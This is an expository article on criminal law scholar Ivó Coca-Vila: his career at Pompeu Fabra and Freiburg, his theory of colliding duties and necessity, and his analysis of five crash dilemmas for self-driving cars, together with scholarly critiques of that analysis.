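# Ivó Coca-Vila: Criminal Law Scholar of Conflicting Duties and Self-Driving Car Dilemmas

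## Career in Barcelona and Freiburg, and the legal concepts behind his work

Ivó Coca-Vila is a Spanish criminal law scholar. He is an associate professor at Pompeu Fabra University in Barcelona and holds a senior research post in Freiburg, Germany, at the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law. Most of his writing concerns the foundations of criminal law. His first book is about the collision of duties, in which a person has two legal obligations and can fulfil either but not both. Spanish publications usually print his name as Coca Vila, and English and German ones as Coca-Vila.

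Readers outside criminal law are most likely to know him for *Self-driving Cars in Dilemmatic Situations* (Coca-Vila, 2017), which applies criminal law's theory of justification to crashes that a self-driving car can no longer avoid. *Criminal Law and Philosophy* published the article online on 5 January 2017 and in print in March 2018. Some writers cite the printed version as Coca-Vila (2018).

Criminal lawyers have argued for more than a century about when one person may harm another to save a third, and self-driving cars raise the same question. A manufacturer has to write a crash algorithm, the rule that determines what the car does when some harm has become unavoidable. A human driver who swerves in a fraction of a second can plead panic or reflex, and a court can then acquit without deciding whether the swerve was right. The manufacturer cannot plead reflex because it writes the rule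 long before any crash, so somebody must decide in advance whom the car may hit.

Estellita and Leite's *Veículos autônomos e direito penal*, a Brazilian collection on autonomous vehicles and criminal law, lists Coca-Vila among eight contributors, alongside established German and Swiss scholars such as Eric Hilgendorf, Sabine Gless and Thomas Weigend. Of the other contributors, Luís Greco wrote a report on Coca-Vila's doctoral thesis, and Tatjana Hörnle now runs a research project with him.

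### Training and posts

Coca-Vila earned his law degree at Pompeu Fabra between 2005 and 2009 and stayed for a master's in law (LL.M.) in 2009–2010. He did practical training at Barcelona's provincial court of appeals in 2009. These dates come from his curriculum vitae, *Prof. Dr. Ivó Coca-Vila, LL.M*, on the website of the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law. From 2011 to 2016 he was a research assistant at Pompeu Fabra under Jesús-María Silva Sánchez and Ricardo Robles Planas, who also supervised his doctorate.

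In 2018 Silva Sánchez won a research award from the Alexander von Humboldt Foundation, a German body that funds stays by foreign scholars. The foundation quotes his nominator as calling him the leading criminal law scholar in the Spanish-speaking world. His host in Germany was Michael Pawlik, professor of criminal law at the University of Freiburg, who also hosted his student.

Coca-Vila had first gone to Pawlik as a doctoral student, from March to December 2013 and again from April 2014 to March 2015. Germany was a natural place to study his topic, the collision of duties. Coca Vila (2017) points out in *La colisión entre razones de obligación en Derecho penal* that for more than thirty years only one work in Spanish, a 1984 monograph by Cuerda Riezu, had treated the topic thoroughly. German scholars had produced several monographs and a series of important articles.

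He defended his thesis on 18 December 2015. Lerman and Dias name the jury in *Introducción*, their preface to a 2018 journal debate about the resulting book. Wolfgang Frisch, an emeritus professor from Germany, presided, with Enrique Peñaranda Ramos as member and Fernando Molina Fernández as secretary. The jury unanimously awarded the thesis cum laude. Lerman and Dias take the names and the grade as a certificate of the work's quality, though such praise is usual when introducing a book. Molina Fernández's presence is probably more significant than they suggest, because the thesis attacks the principle of preponderant interest, the idea that one should settle a conflict by saving whichever interest weighs more overall. In 2000 he had published what Coca Vila himself cites as the fundamental treatment of that principle.

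Coca-Vila's doctorate carries an "international" mention, which he earned through his two stays in Freiburg, a part of the thesis written in German, reports from Pawlik and Greco, and Frisch's seat on the jury. The *ZStW*, a prestigious German criminal law journal, accepted the German part for publication.

The Barcelona publisher Atelier released the thesis in 2016 as the 576-page book *La colisión de deberes en Derecho penal*. Coca-Vila presented its ideas at seminars in Buenos Aires and in Talca, Chile, and the Spanish article of 2017 began as a paper for those seminars. In 2018 the law faculty of Pompeu Fabra gave the thesis its award for the best dissertation of 2015–2016. EUTOPIA's *Dr. Ivó Coca*, a short profile from an alliance of European universities, mentions an "Extraordinary PhD Award", which may be the same prize.

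After the defence he returned to Freiburg, where he was Pawlik's postdoctoral research assistant in 2016–2017. On 1 July 2017 he began a Humboldt Foundation fellowship, again with Pawlik as host. His research broadened to the theory of punishment, what makes conduct a crime, and the border between the core of criminal law and minor regulatory offences. According to the institute's curriculum vitae, the fellowship ran from 2017 to 2019 and overlapped with a junior lectureship at Pompeu Fabra from 2018 to 2020. With Robles Planas and another colleague, Pastor Muñoz, he also translated one of Pawlik's books into Spanish.

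In 2020 he won a grant from the Ramón y Cajal programme, a Spanish state scheme for postdoctoral researchers, and became a full-time senior researcher at the Max Planck Institute, which is also in Freiburg but separate from the university. He went part-time there in 2021, when Universitat Pompeu Fabra in Barcelona offered him a longer contract. This tenure-track contract in criminal law, a fixed-term position that can lead to a permanent one, covers 1 November 2021 to 31 October 2026 (Universitat Pompeu Fabra, 2021).

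According to the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law, Coca-Vila has been an associate professor at Pompeu Fabra since 2025. The institute still lists him as a senior researcher, and he leads or co-leads four projects there. In one of them, he, Lucas Montenegro and Svenja Schwartz study when duties arise in criminal law and how far they depend on a person's ability to comply. This is close to a more general form of the problem in his thesis.

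### Offence, justification and excuse

Coca-Vila writes for readers trained in the German approach to criminal law, which Spanish scholars largely share. They ask up to three questions about any suspected crime, in a fixed order. The first is whether the conduct fits the legal description of an offence. If it does, they ask whether there is a justification, such as self-defence, that makes normally criminal conduct lawful. If there is none, they ask whether there is an excuse, which removes the blame but leaves the conduct unlawful.

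A passer-by who smashes the window of a parked car damages someone else's property, which fits the definition of an offence. If she does it to get a baby out of the heat, she has a justification and has done nothing unlawful.

The standard example of an excuse is the ancient case of the plank of Carneades. Two shipwrecked men reach a plank that will carry only one of them, and one pushes the other off to drown. German law does not justify the survivor's act, because the life he saved does not outweigh the life he took. The act is therefore unlawful, but he goes unpunished under section 35 of the German Criminal Code, which excuses people who commit an unlawful act to save their own life, limb or liberty, or that of someone close to them, unless they could be expected to accept the danger.

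The difference has consequences for the victim. The owner of the car must put up with the broken window, since the woman who breaks it is within her rights. The man on the plank may fight back, because the attack on him is unlawful. The difference also explains why Coca-Vila looks for the answer to the car problem among the justifications. An excuse of this kind is for people who fear for themselves or their families, whereas a programmer is in no danger and chooses among hypothetical strangers.

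### Duties to act, duties to refrain and guarantor duties

Criminal lawyers also call duties to refrain prohibitions and duties to act mandates. A prohibition forbids pushing a man into the harbour, for example, and a mandate requires anyone who sees him drowning to throw him a rope.

Article 195 of the Spanish Criminal Code imposes a general duty to rescue on everyone. A stranger who walks past a drowning man is guilty of breaching that duty, but not of killing him. A guarantor duty is a much stronger duty to protect someone, and the law can punish its breach like active harm. A father who watches his small child drown when he could have pulled the child out is liable for homicide.

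Coca Vila explains who is a guarantor by the source of the duty. Parents and public officials owe protection because of their role in an institution, the family or the state, on which other people's freedom depends. Other guarantors must act because the danger comes from their own sphere. The owner of a savage dog must keep it away from the neighbours, and a driver who has carelessly knocked down a pedestrian must make sure the pedestrian gets help. People can also become guarantors by actually taking on the task of containing a particular risk, as a lifeguard does.

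The weight of a duty matters when two people need help at once. If a father can save only one of two drowning people, his son or a stranger, criminal lawyers commonly hold that he must save his son. Some object that this preference ranks one human life above another, which the law otherwise does not do.

### Self-defence and the two kinds of necessity

Three justifications allow a person in danger to shift that danger onto someone else. How much each one allows depends on the other person's connection to the danger.

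In Coca-Vila's account, self-defence is an almost unlimited right against an attacker who is fully responsible for the attack. The person under attack need not weigh her interests against the attacker's. She may break a robber's arm to keep her handbag, although an arm is worth more than a handbag. The right is limited only when the harm would be extremely disproportionate, so she may not shoot a boy for running off with an apple.

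Defensive necessity is the right to avert a danger by harming the person partly responsible for it, unless that person's interests far outweigh those being protected. A person can be partly responsible through, for example, carelessness or a mistake about the law. Suppose a cyclist who has neglected his brakes speeds down a narrow path towards a walker. She may push him into the hedge, even if he breaks a wrist, but she may not push him over a cliff to avoid a bruise.

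Aggressive necessity is the narrow right to shift a danger onto an uninvolved person when the interest saved substantially outweighs the one harmed. For example, a hiker caught in a blizzard may break into a stranger's hut. Section 34 of the German Criminal Code sets this threshold and requires judges to consider the legal interests on both sides and the degree of danger facing them. A common example of the limit, which Coca Vila repeats, is a father whose son is drowning. He may take somebody's small boat without permission, but he may not gravely injure a bystander to get to the boy, because a life substantially outweighs the use of a boat but, on the usual view, not a grave injury.

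The two forms of necessity differ most when the interests are equal, such as one life against another, because the outcome then depends on who is responsible for the danger. Defensive necessity, as Coca-Vila understands it, permits the endangered person to save herself by sacrificing whoever carelessly caused the danger, but aggressive necessity does not permit her to sacrifice someone who had nothing to do with it.

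Coca-Vila explains this asymmetry through two principles. He bases self-defence and defensive necessity on autonomy, the principle that each person runs their own sphere of freedom, answers for harm that comes from it and bears their own bad luck. Aggressive necessity is an exception based on solidarity, which sometimes requires people to help others or tolerate some interference for their sake. He keeps this exception narrow because the person who bears the burden has done nothing to deserve it.

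A helper may use the same rights on behalf of the person in danger, so a bystander could push the runaway cyclist aside just as the walker could. Cases are more complicated when the helper has a duty to both people. Coca Vila imagines a driver who keeps speeding although his passenger begs him to stop and let her out. He crashes, both are badly hurt, and a doctor has time to treat only one of them.

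The doctor has two duties to act and cannot fulfil both, though he is in no danger himself and has attacked nobody. Coca Vila compares the positions of the two patients. The driver caused the danger, so by the logic of defensive necessity the passenger has the better claim. By contrast, if two children are drowning through nobody's fault, equally far from their father, neither has a right to escape at the other's expense. The father's guarantor duty does not help him choose, since he owes it to both.

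## The monograph: how the law should settle a conflict between duties

In his book, Coca-Vila argues against the textbook rules on the collision of duties and proposes a procedure to replace them. He makes the same argument much more briefly in his 2017 Spanish article.

### The textbook rules and his objections

Most German criminal lawyers hold that only duties to act can collide. They think two prohibitions always leave a person some lawful course. When a duty to act conflicts with a prohibition, they apply the rule for aggressive necessity, under which the person must refrain unless acting would save a substantially weightier interest. When two duties to act conflict, the person must save the weightier interest, and may choose if the interests are equal. Coca Vila notes that most Spanish authors also count conflicts between acting and refraining as collisions, but give refraining the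 same priority.

He finds this priority hard to reconcile with the rest of criminal law. Article 11 of the Spanish Criminal Code treats certain omissions by guarantors as equivalent to actively causing the harm. If the omission is as bad as the act, it is unclear why the duty to refrain should take priority whenever the interests are equal. Defenders of the priority point to the high threshold for aggressive necessity. Coca-Vila attributes that threshold to the limits of solidarity instead, because the same threshold applies equally to a guarantor who appeals to solidarity to justify a failure to act.

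Coca-Vila rejects preponderant interest both as a method and as a principle. He argues that the method is arbitrary because its supporters list factors that matter but have no rule for deciding what to weigh or how to convert it all into a common measure. Many of them reach the usual preference for the son over the stranger by counting the father's guarantor duty as a factor. But if the aim is to save the weightier interest, the father's duty should make no difference, because the two lives weigh the same.

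Fernando Sánchez Lázaro, who reviewed the book in *ExLibris* (Muñoz de Morales Romero, Rodríguez Horcajo and colleagues, 2018), thinks this complaint overlooks the best version of the method. He admires the book but is surprised that more than five hundred pages full of weighing and ranking never cite Robert Alexy, the Kiel legal theorist who has led the debate on balancing for forty years. He grants that Spanish scholars mostly weigh interests by rough judgment, but suggests that Alexy's more exact theory might avoid the charge of arbitrariness and might even improve Coca-Vila's own system, which also involves weighing.

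The omission is a real gap, but a better formula would fix only the method. Coca-Vila objects that the principle itself is collectivist. It justifies one person's loss by another's greater interest, and he does not see why that interest should matter to the person who loses out. Under the principle of autonomy, nobody may add her goods to other people's to maximise the total. Counting her autonomy as one more factor does not meet his objection, because he thinks the interests should not be weighed at all. Sánchez Lázaro broadly agrees with him on this point.

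Some lawyers defend the principle on individualist grounds. They argue that selfish people would agree in advance to save the greater interest in an emergency, because the agreement lowers everyone's risk. Coca-Vila accepts this for definite groups whose members have promised, openly or tacitly, to help one another, but he denies that a whole society is such a group. In his view, the person struck by a misfortune must by default bear it, even when somebody else would suffer less from it. He admits that this distributes losses inefficiently, but regards that as part of what legal freedom means. Readers who would accept the agreement themselves will probably disagree with him.

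### Why true duties never collide

Lawyers commonly explain conflicts between duties with the maxim that nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. Coca-Vila takes the maxim more strictly than most. The law cannot oblige a father who cannot swim to swim out to his son, and Coca-Vila argues that it is just as pointless to oblige a father to save both his sons when he can reach only one. In his view, duties exist to guide a choice among things a person can do, so two demands that a person cannot meet together cannot both be duties.

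In Coca-Vila's account, the conflict is between grounds of obligation. Each is a valid claim by itself, but it does not bind anyone until the competing claims have been considered. The idea comes from Kant, and Coca-Vila names the German scholar Jan Joerden as its leading modern advocate in criminal law. For Coca-Vila, the losing claim never becomes a duty, so leaving it unfulfilled does not even meet the definition of an offence. Most scholars instead treat a collision as a justification for breaking one of two duties.

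The Argentine scholar Alejandra Verde disagrees. Coca Vila quotes and answers her main objections in *Réplica a “¿Disolución de colisiones de deberes jurídicos?”, por Alejandra Verde* (2018). Verde holds that the conflict between duties is real and that this is why legal systems contain special rules for resolving it. In her view, a duty that loses to a stronger one is still a duty. She also worries that talk of grounds leaves the decision to the agent instead of the law.

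He replies that he denies true collisions because a duty presupposes the ability to fulfil it, not because the law can resolve them. Grounds of obligation are legal claims and have nothing to do with the agent's motives. Verde calls the provisional claim a duty, while Coca-Vila reserves the word for the final one, so he concludes that they disagree mainly about terminology.

That is largely right, but the wording matters if the father saves neither son. If he had two duties, he breached both without justification and seems to be guilty of two homicides, whereas if he had a single duty to save one boy or the other, he is guilty of one. Coca-Vila relies on this example, although he concedes that his overall argument for moving the problem into the definition of the offence is weak.

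### Comparing the two people in danger

When duties conflict, the two people in need have a relationship with each other, and each has one with the person who must help. Coca-Vila examines these relationships separately, starting with the one between the people in need because one of them will bear the loss. Lerman and Dias describe his procedure as much more complex than ordinary weighing, but think it has firmer foundations.

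Coca-Vila first asks how far each person in need is responsible for the danger, and whether either has a special duty to accept risk. The answers determine how much weightier one person's interest must be before she may escape at the other's expense. These thresholds follow the rules of self-defence and of defensive and aggressive necessity.

He weighs the interests only after that. He considers the value of what is at stake, the severity and likelihood of the harm, and the chance that a rescue would succeed. He does not count responsibility again at this stage. Suppose a fire has trapped a firefighter together with the woman he came to rescue. His job requires him to accept danger, so he may save himself at her expense only if his interest considerably outweighs hers. He may not do so here, because their lives have equal weight.

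Coca-Vila therefore still weighs the interests at stake, but only a large difference between them can decide which duty prevails. A father who can save only one of two bicycles need not choose the one worth €2,000 over the one worth €1,975. But if one son is drowning while the other's expensive watch sinks, the father must save the drowning son, and the other must accept the loss of his watch out of solidarity with his brother.

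### Who bears undeserved bad luck

Often neither person has a right to escape at the other's expense. In those cases, Coca-Vila asks which of them is the dominus, the person who must bear an undeserved danger by default. The term comes from a Latin maxim, *casum sentit dominus*, under which an accidental loss stays with the person it happens to. A hospital patient who will die without a new kidney is the dominus, so a doctor may not take one from somebody in the waiting room who has nothing to do with the danger.

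Supporters of the priority of refraining would reach the same result. They say a doctor who intervened would be "playing God" with a fate that was already settled. Coca-Vila answers with a case from the German scholar Claus Roxin. A lorry whose driver has lost consciousness is heading towards a woman in her car. She can pull away in time, but then her car won't stop the lorry, which will certainly kill a third person.

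Suppose a woman escapes an oncoming lorry, and the person behind her dies as a result. Coca-Vila denies that she has committed homicide, because she has only used an escape that was hers to use. In his view, the person behind her was the dominus from the start, even though the lorry was heading for her. To find the dominus, he follows the expected course of the harm but disregards anything that people may do in the ordinary exercise of their own rights. English-speaking philosophers call this problem "ducking harm". A man in a queue may step out of a bullet's path even if it then hits the next person, but he may not grab that person as a shield.

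So Coca-Vila uses the distinction between shifting a danger and merely avoiding it to settle much of what other lawyers settle by distinguishing acting from refraining. Whether someone has shifted a danger or merely avoided it is not always clear. Coca-Vila admits that neutral uses of one's rights are easiest to identify where detailed rules, such as traffic law, govern what everyone may do, and much harder elsewhere.

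Two or more people can be domini of the same danger. *Los límites de la normativización del Derecho penal en situaciones de necesidad* (Cuello Contreras 2022), a detailed critical study of the book, reports the example of a mountain guide who can save five climbers from an avalanche only by diverting it onto a sixth. In Coca-Vila's view, the avalanche threatened all six from the beginning, so a guide who diverts it does not draw in an outsider. Coca-Vila treats the claims of domini of the same danger as equal and does not require each to bear their own misfortune. If two drowning children each had to do so, their father would have no duty to save either, and both would die.

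### Comparing the strength of the duties

If the two people in need still rank equally, Coca-Vila turns to what the helper owes each of them. He divides duties into three classes, according to how far each stems from a free decision by the person who bears it.

Duties of full competence are the strongest. They include the duty not to actively harm others, a parent's core duties to a child, the duties of someone who has taken on a protective task, and the duty to rescue a person one has culpably endangered. Duties of preferential competence come next. They include weaker family duties and the duty to rescue someone one has endangered by accident. The general duty to rescue strangers is a duty of minimal competence, because it depends hardly at all on any choice the rescuer has made.

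A duty in a stronger class takes priority over one in a weaker class, and duties in the same class are equal. In one of the book's examples cited by Cuello Contreras, a lifeguard must save a bather in his pool before his own brother in the pool next door, because he has undertaken to protect the bather. In another, a railway guard may have to choose between clearing a block of snow that will cause a fatal accident and rescuing his drowning son. Both are full duties, so neither takes priority.

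Coca-Vila rejects the objection that this ranks human lives. He argues that the lives are equal but that the law protects some claims to rescue more strongly than others. He compares the stranger to an ordinary creditor in a bankruptcy, whose claim is valid but comes after a privileged creditor's.

Coca-Vila takes the three classes from his supervisor, Silva Sánchez, who thought the usual division into guarantor duties and the general duty to rescue was too crude. Pawlik is the main influence on the underlying principles, which Cuello Contreras traces back to Kant and Hegel. Kant supplied the principle of autonomy, and with it the duty to leave other people's spheres alone. Hegel added that freedom is empty without real means to exercise it, which institutions such as the family and the state provide. Pawlik used Hegel's point to give the principle of solidarity a definite place in criminal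 law, and Coca-Vila applies the result to collisions of duties.

### The duty that results

The comparison can end in three ways. If one ground of obligation is stronger, it becomes the person's only duty. If the grounds are equal, the person has a single duty to fulfil one or the other. Occasionally the law can reduce both until they are compatible. Coca-Vila's example is a doctor with one last dose of blood and two patients. If one patient got the whole dose, that patient would recover completely and the other would die. Giving each patient half would save both, though both would suffer some injury from lack of blood. The doctor then has two reduced duties. Coca-Vila says that criminal lawyers have not explored this solution, and he only sketches it. His reply to Verde mentions only the first two outcomes.

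A father has two drowning sons and can save only one. Neither boy may escape at his brother's expense, both are domini, and the father owes each a duty of full competence. He must therefore save one, and he may choose which. He need not draw lots, and his motives are legally irrelevant, however ugly they are.

Some scholars hold that the father acts lawfully in saving one boy, but that other people may still use force to make him save the second boy instead. Coca-Vila thinks this would invite a fight in which both boys might die. In his view, each boy had a chance of rescue only because both claims gave way to a rule under which one of them might lose, so the loser cannot reject that rule once the father has chosen. A boy who struggles for his life may have an excuse, but he has no right to obstruct the rescue.

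Coca-Vila compares this to general average in maritime law. Under that rule, when a captain throws cargo overboard to save a ship, the owners of the surviving cargo share the loss. The comparison is imperfect because nobody can share the loss of a child's life in that way. His stronger argument is that every alternative gives both boys worse prospects at the outset.

According to Cuello Contreras, the book leaves the choice open even if one option saves two lives and the other only one. This follows from Coca-Vila's refusal to add up different people's interests, and many readers will find it the hardest consequence to accept.

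Suppose that a son has culpably endangered a stranger, both are drowning, and the father can save only one. Their lives are equal, but the son is responsible for the danger, so the stranger has the better right. The procedure stops there, and the father must save the stranger, although he owes his son a far stronger duty. Coca-Vila gives priority to the relationship between the people in need because they have shaped it by their conduct, and he thinks desert should govern the distribution of scarce help. The law may excuse a father who cannot bring himself to comply, but the stranger could still defend himself against the father.

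### Whether weighing and the priority of refraining can go

Cuello Contreras considers this system better than the traditional collection of ad hoc criteria and agrees with most of its results, but he denies that it can do without the principles it is supposed to replace. He argues that criminal law exists to protect goods such as life and property, and that a justification always involves weighing one good against another. This objection has limited force against Coca-Vila, because his procedure does weigh interests once it has set a threshold, and the two differ over how much that weighing may decide.

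Cuello Contreras's defence of the priority of refraining is more troublesome for Coca-Vila. He says nobody can have a duty to kill in order to save a life. Coca-Vila can explain why a father may not kill a bystander to save his son, since the bystander is not a dominus. But if a wife has put a third person in mortal danger and her husband can save the victim only by killing her, he would seem to have a duty to do so. The victim has the better right, and on Coca-Vila's premises it should not matter whether the husband must act or refrain. Cuello Contreras is sure that Coca-Vila would never demand this, and takes that reluctance as evidence that the difference between acting and refraining still matters.

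They also disagree about the father who can save either his son or a stranger when neither is to blame. Cuello Contreras thinks the stronger duty gives the father a good reason to save his son but does not make it unlawful to save the stranger. Two of Coca-Vila's examiners, Peñaranda Ramos and Molina Fernández, had already made this objection at his thesis defence. Coca-Vila answered that the son has a right to be saved, which the father is not free to set aside. He thinks a father who lets his son drown to rescue a stranger acts unlawfully but deserves a much lighter sentence, whereas Cuello Contreras would acquit him.

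## Five crash dilemmas for self-driving cars and his answers

*Self-driving Cars in Dilemmatic Situations* applies Coca-Vila's theory of colliding duties to car crashes, because a car that must hit one of two people has to break one of two prohibitions, much as a father who can save only one of his two drowning sons has to fail the other. Two of the paper's five test cases, an emergency lane and a car with a motorcyclist close behind it, also appear in his writing on duties.

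Coca-Vila asks what the car ought to do, and leaves aside whether the programmer, the maker or the user should be liable when it does something else. Unlike a driver, a programmer cannot claim to have acted on reflex, and does not know who the victim will be or whether the emergency will ever happen. Coca-Vila thinks legislation should set the rule, rather than companies or buyers.

### The selfish car and the utilitarian car

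Some writers want every car to protect its occupant, however much harm this causes others. Nick Belay, whom Coca-Vila treats as their representative, argues that self-preservation is ethically neutral and that society accepts it. Another argument, a commercial one, is that if people refuse to buy a car that might sacrifice them, they will keep driving themselves, and the expected fall in accidents, which Coca-Vila puts at 90 per cent, will not happen.

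He answers that the rule leads to contradictions once everybody in a conflict claims it, and that a wish to survive gives nobody a right to kill. He thinks the buyers' fear will fade as long as the law also rejects the opposite extreme, a car that sacrifices its passenger for the good of society. This conclusion is too quick, because the occupant dies in his own first case, and a nervous buyer may not care whether he dies for the good of society or for the principle of autonomy.

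Supporters of the utilitarian car want it to minimise total harm. They say that the law of necessity already works this way, and that a computer can make calculations that a frightened driver cannot. Coca-Vila repeats his objections to preponderant interest and adds the practical objection that a general instruction to weigh everything does not give software the definite answer it needs, since a program, unlike a judge, cannot fall back on a sense of justice.

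He also lists parts of criminal law that the lesser evil cannot explain. An owner may destroy her own property on a whim. Courts punish intentional killing more severely than negligent killing, although the victim dies in both cases. The fact that most people would give up their own car to escape serious injury does not explain why the law may take someone's car to save a stranger.

### The pavement and the elderly cyclist

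In the first case, a car's brakes suddenly fail. It can save its only occupant by mounting the pavement, where it would certainly kill a pedestrian. The occupant could appeal only to aggressive necessity, since the pedestrian has nothing to do with the failure and is not taking part in road traffic. One life does not substantially outweigh another, so the car may not mount the pavement, and the occupant dies. Coca-Vila adds in a note that people who choose to travel by car must accept the consequences of a hazardous activity.

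Suarez (2022) reaches the same answer in *Inteligencia Artificial y Derecho Penal*. She draws on *Coches autopilotados en situaciones de necesidad*, the Spanish counterpart of Coca-Vila's article, and quotes its phrase for what carmakers must build in, a "moral de excepción" (morality for exceptional cases). She also reports that Luís Greco rejects merely excusing the programmer, partly because that would concede that distributing the cars is unlawful.

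In the second case, about ten young adults run recklessly into a city street. The car, travelling at the correct speed, swerves towards the hard shoulder, where its sensors detect an elderly cyclist whom it will almost certainly kill. The occupant is safe either way. As in his book, Coca-Vila begins with the relationship between the people in danger. Because the young people carelessly caused the emergency, the rule of defensive necessity favours the cyclist. They may be saved at his expense only if their interests substantially outweigh his.

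Coca-Vila forbids both adding lives together and ranking them, so ten lives do not outweigh one. He does not see why the elderly cyclist's right to defend himself should shrink because more people have endangered him. By the same reasoning, a drowning swimmer does not lose her claim to protection because a thousand bathers would otherwise suffer jellyfish stings. The cyclist's age does not lower the value of his life either. Age can matter only indirectly, through the likelihood and severity of harm, since a collision that bruises an athlete may kill an old man. The car must therefore steer towards the group.

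The group's carelessness makes this answer easier to accept. But on Coca-Vila's premises, their number would not matter even if the ten had been crossing on a green light. Either they would have to bear the danger because the car was heading for them, or they and the cyclist would be domini of the same danger and the car would have to draw lots. A fair draw would kill five and a half people on average, whereas a car that minimised harm would kill one.

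Santoni de Sio (2017), in *Killing by Autonomous Vehicles and the Legal Doctrine of Necessity*, discusses similar choices under Anglo-American law. He is also sceptical of adding up lives, partly because they have no common measure. But he would not let the young people's carelessness decide the case. He argues that drivers control dangerous machines and so owe care even to negligent pedestrians and cyclists. A careless pedestrian may receive less compensation, but the victim's carelessness is no defence to negligent homicide unless it was the sole proximate cause of the death. He therefore rejects programming cars to hit people who cross on red in preference to others.

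Santoni de Sio's legal examples concern drivers who were at fault and want to escape punishment, whereas Coca-Vila's car has done nothing wrong and must hit somebody. The two might agree on the result, because Santoni de Sio also holds that a car should not systematically hit people who would be safe without its decision, such as the cyclist.

### The emergency lane and the meaning of neutral conduct

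In the third case, a passenger will die unless the car turns into an emergency braking lane, where it would kill two children playing in the sand. Coca-Vila concludes that the car must enter the lane, though he expects most continental lawyers to treat this like the pavement case and forbid the turn.

His answer depends on who the dominus is. As in his book, he disregards "neutral" conduct when identifying the dominus, and he counts following an existing plan as neutral. In his example, a railway signalman who follows the contingency plan and diverts a train to prevent a head-on collision acts neutrally, even if a disoriented passenger is standing on the side track. An emergency lane is also part of a plan made in advance. The children are therefore in danger from the outset, although the car is not yet heading for them, and they could shift that danger to the car's passenger only if their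 interests substantially outweighed his.

This is the least convincing of the five answers. Road authorities build emergency lanes on the assumption that they will be empty, so a plan to send runaway cars there does not obviously apply when two children are in the lane. Similarly, a green light permits a driver to move off, but not to run over someone still on the crossing. Coca-Vila could reply that the driver at the lights loses only a little time by waiting, while the passenger would lose his life. But then the result depends on how much each person stands to lose, and the passenger stands to lose no more than either child.

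The emergency lane case also differs from the one Coca-Vila uses to support his answer, which is close to Roxin's case of the woman who escapes an oncoming lorry. A man drives away from a runaway lorry that would only have injured him, and the lorry then kills two children playing behind his car. Many readers will agree with Coca-Vila that the man acts lawfully, because he only gets out of the way of somebody else's lorry. In the emergency lane, however, the passenger's own car kills the children. Under the principle of autonomy, people answer for harm that comes from their own sphere, and Coca-Vila's remark about the consequences of choosing to travel by car supports the same view.

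It is also hard to tell in advance which conduct is neutral. For Coca-Vila, a manoeuvre is neutral if people generally expect it, even if no legal duty requires it. He thinks a driver who loses control in the third lane of a motorway may not cross to the first lane and hit someone else, because lanes create an expectation about where cars will go. But if a car cannot brake and can steer broadly among people walking on a road, he considers all of them domini, including those the car would have missed.

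A programmer would need a list of expected manoeuvres, but what people expect may depend on how cars are programmed. If every manufacturer made its cars mount the pavement in an emergency, people would come to expect that. Coca-Vila surely would not accept that expectation as a reason to kill pedestrians, so he needs a further rule about which expectations count.

Santoni de Sio's principle about people who would otherwise be safe would protect the children. He also borrows a test from the legal scholar G. C. Christie, under which anyone who calls a killing justified must accept that the victim's family may not resist it. If Coca-Vila is right, a father who saw the car turning into the lane would have no right to push it off course to save his children.

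### Drawing lots between two careless people

The German jurist Harro Otto devised the fourth case in the early 1970s, with a human driver. A careless pedestrian steps into the road in front of a car while a motorcyclist is following the car too closely. If the car brakes, the motorcyclist will hit its rear window and die. If it does not brake, it will kill the pedestrian.

Under the priority of refraining, the car must not brake, because braking would actively kill the motorcyclist. Even defenders of the priority try to avoid this result. Some redescribe the ban on killing the motorcyclist as a duty to maintain speed, and others redescribe the duty to brake as a prohibition. Either way, two duties of the same kind conflict, and the driver may choose between them. Coca-Vila thinks these attempts only show that the distinction between acting and refraining cannot resolve the conflict.

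He treats the pedestrian and the motorcyclist as equally responsible, and their lives have equal value. They form what German lawyers call a primary community of danger, in which everyone is part of the emergency from the start. Another example is the crew of a hot-air balloon that will crash unless two people go overboard. In a secondary community of danger, one endangered person shifts the harm to somebody who was not involved, as the occupant in the pavement case would. Since neither the pedestrian nor the motorcyclist is an outsider, the law permits either outcome.

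A father in this position may save whichever son he likes, but Coca-Vila wants the car to choose at random. A lottery treats both people equally and prevents a programmer from building in racist or sexist preferences. A human rescuer may not have time to draw lots, but a computer does. The car also acts on the result at once, so nobody can manipulate the draw or its execution. Coca-Vila knows that many people find it degrading to gamble with lives, but he sees no better method when there is no reason to prefer either person.

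The lottery would give each side even odds, however many people were on it. If two pedestrians were in danger on one side and one motorcyclist on the other, some philosophers would give the pair a two-thirds chance of being saved. Coca-Vila rejects this because he sees no reason why the person who happens to be alone should have a worse chance.

It makes sense to treat the car differently from the father, because he makes one choice, while a programmer's preference would apply in every car that runs the software. Deciding when two people are equally at fault is harder. A pedestrian who did not look and a motorcyclist who followed a few metres too closely have made different mistakes, and Coca-Vila offers no scale for comparing them. Santoni de Sio also finds coin-flipping less attractive in crashes than in rescues, where doing nothing is clearly the worst option.

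### The motorcyclist without a helmet

In the last case, a car on a motorway is about to hit and kill a motorcyclist who is not wearing a helmet. It can avoid him only by changing lanes and hitting a second motorcyclist, whose helmet and protective clothing would leave her with only mild injuries. The car's occupant is safe either way.

Coca-Vila regards the rider without a helmet as the dominus because he is in the car's lane. Aggressive necessity would normally let him shift the danger to the other rider, since a life substantially outweighs a mild injury. But he broke the helmet rule. Had he obeyed it, both riders would have faced only slight injuries, and the car would have had to stay in its lane. Ignoring the violation would reward his carelessness, but treating him as though he were wearing a helmet would condemn him to death for it.

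As a compromise, Coca-Vila gives people who culpably cause their own emergency a weaker right to be saved through harm to others. A badly equipped mountaineer may break into a hut to save his life, but not to avoid a moderate risk of minor injury. Coca-Vila applies the same restriction to the rider, although he did not cause the emergency and only made its consequences worse. The car may hit the second rider only if the interest it saves is vastly greater than hers. It must therefore change lanes if she will suffer only minimal, curable harm. If she would break a bone, it must stay in its lane, even though the first rider will die.

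Noah Goodall, an early writer on the ethics of crash algorithms, worried that such programming would make it safer to ride without a helmet. Coca-Vila replies that riding without one would remain illegal, that the injured rider could claim compensation from the person who benefited, and that the exception is too narrow to rely on. Santoni de Sio would not let a car choose its target by how well protected the target is. He thinks people who use private vehicles have all taken the same risk, and that choosing this way might discourage investment in safety. He also rejects targeting riders because they have no helmet, so a car programmed according to his view would presumably stay in its lane.

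Coca-Vila's rule is fairer to the second rider than simple harm minimisation, but it requires a very precise forecast. Before hitting a motorcyclist on a motorway, the car would have to predict whether she would suffer bruises or a fracture.

### Whether these are the right questions

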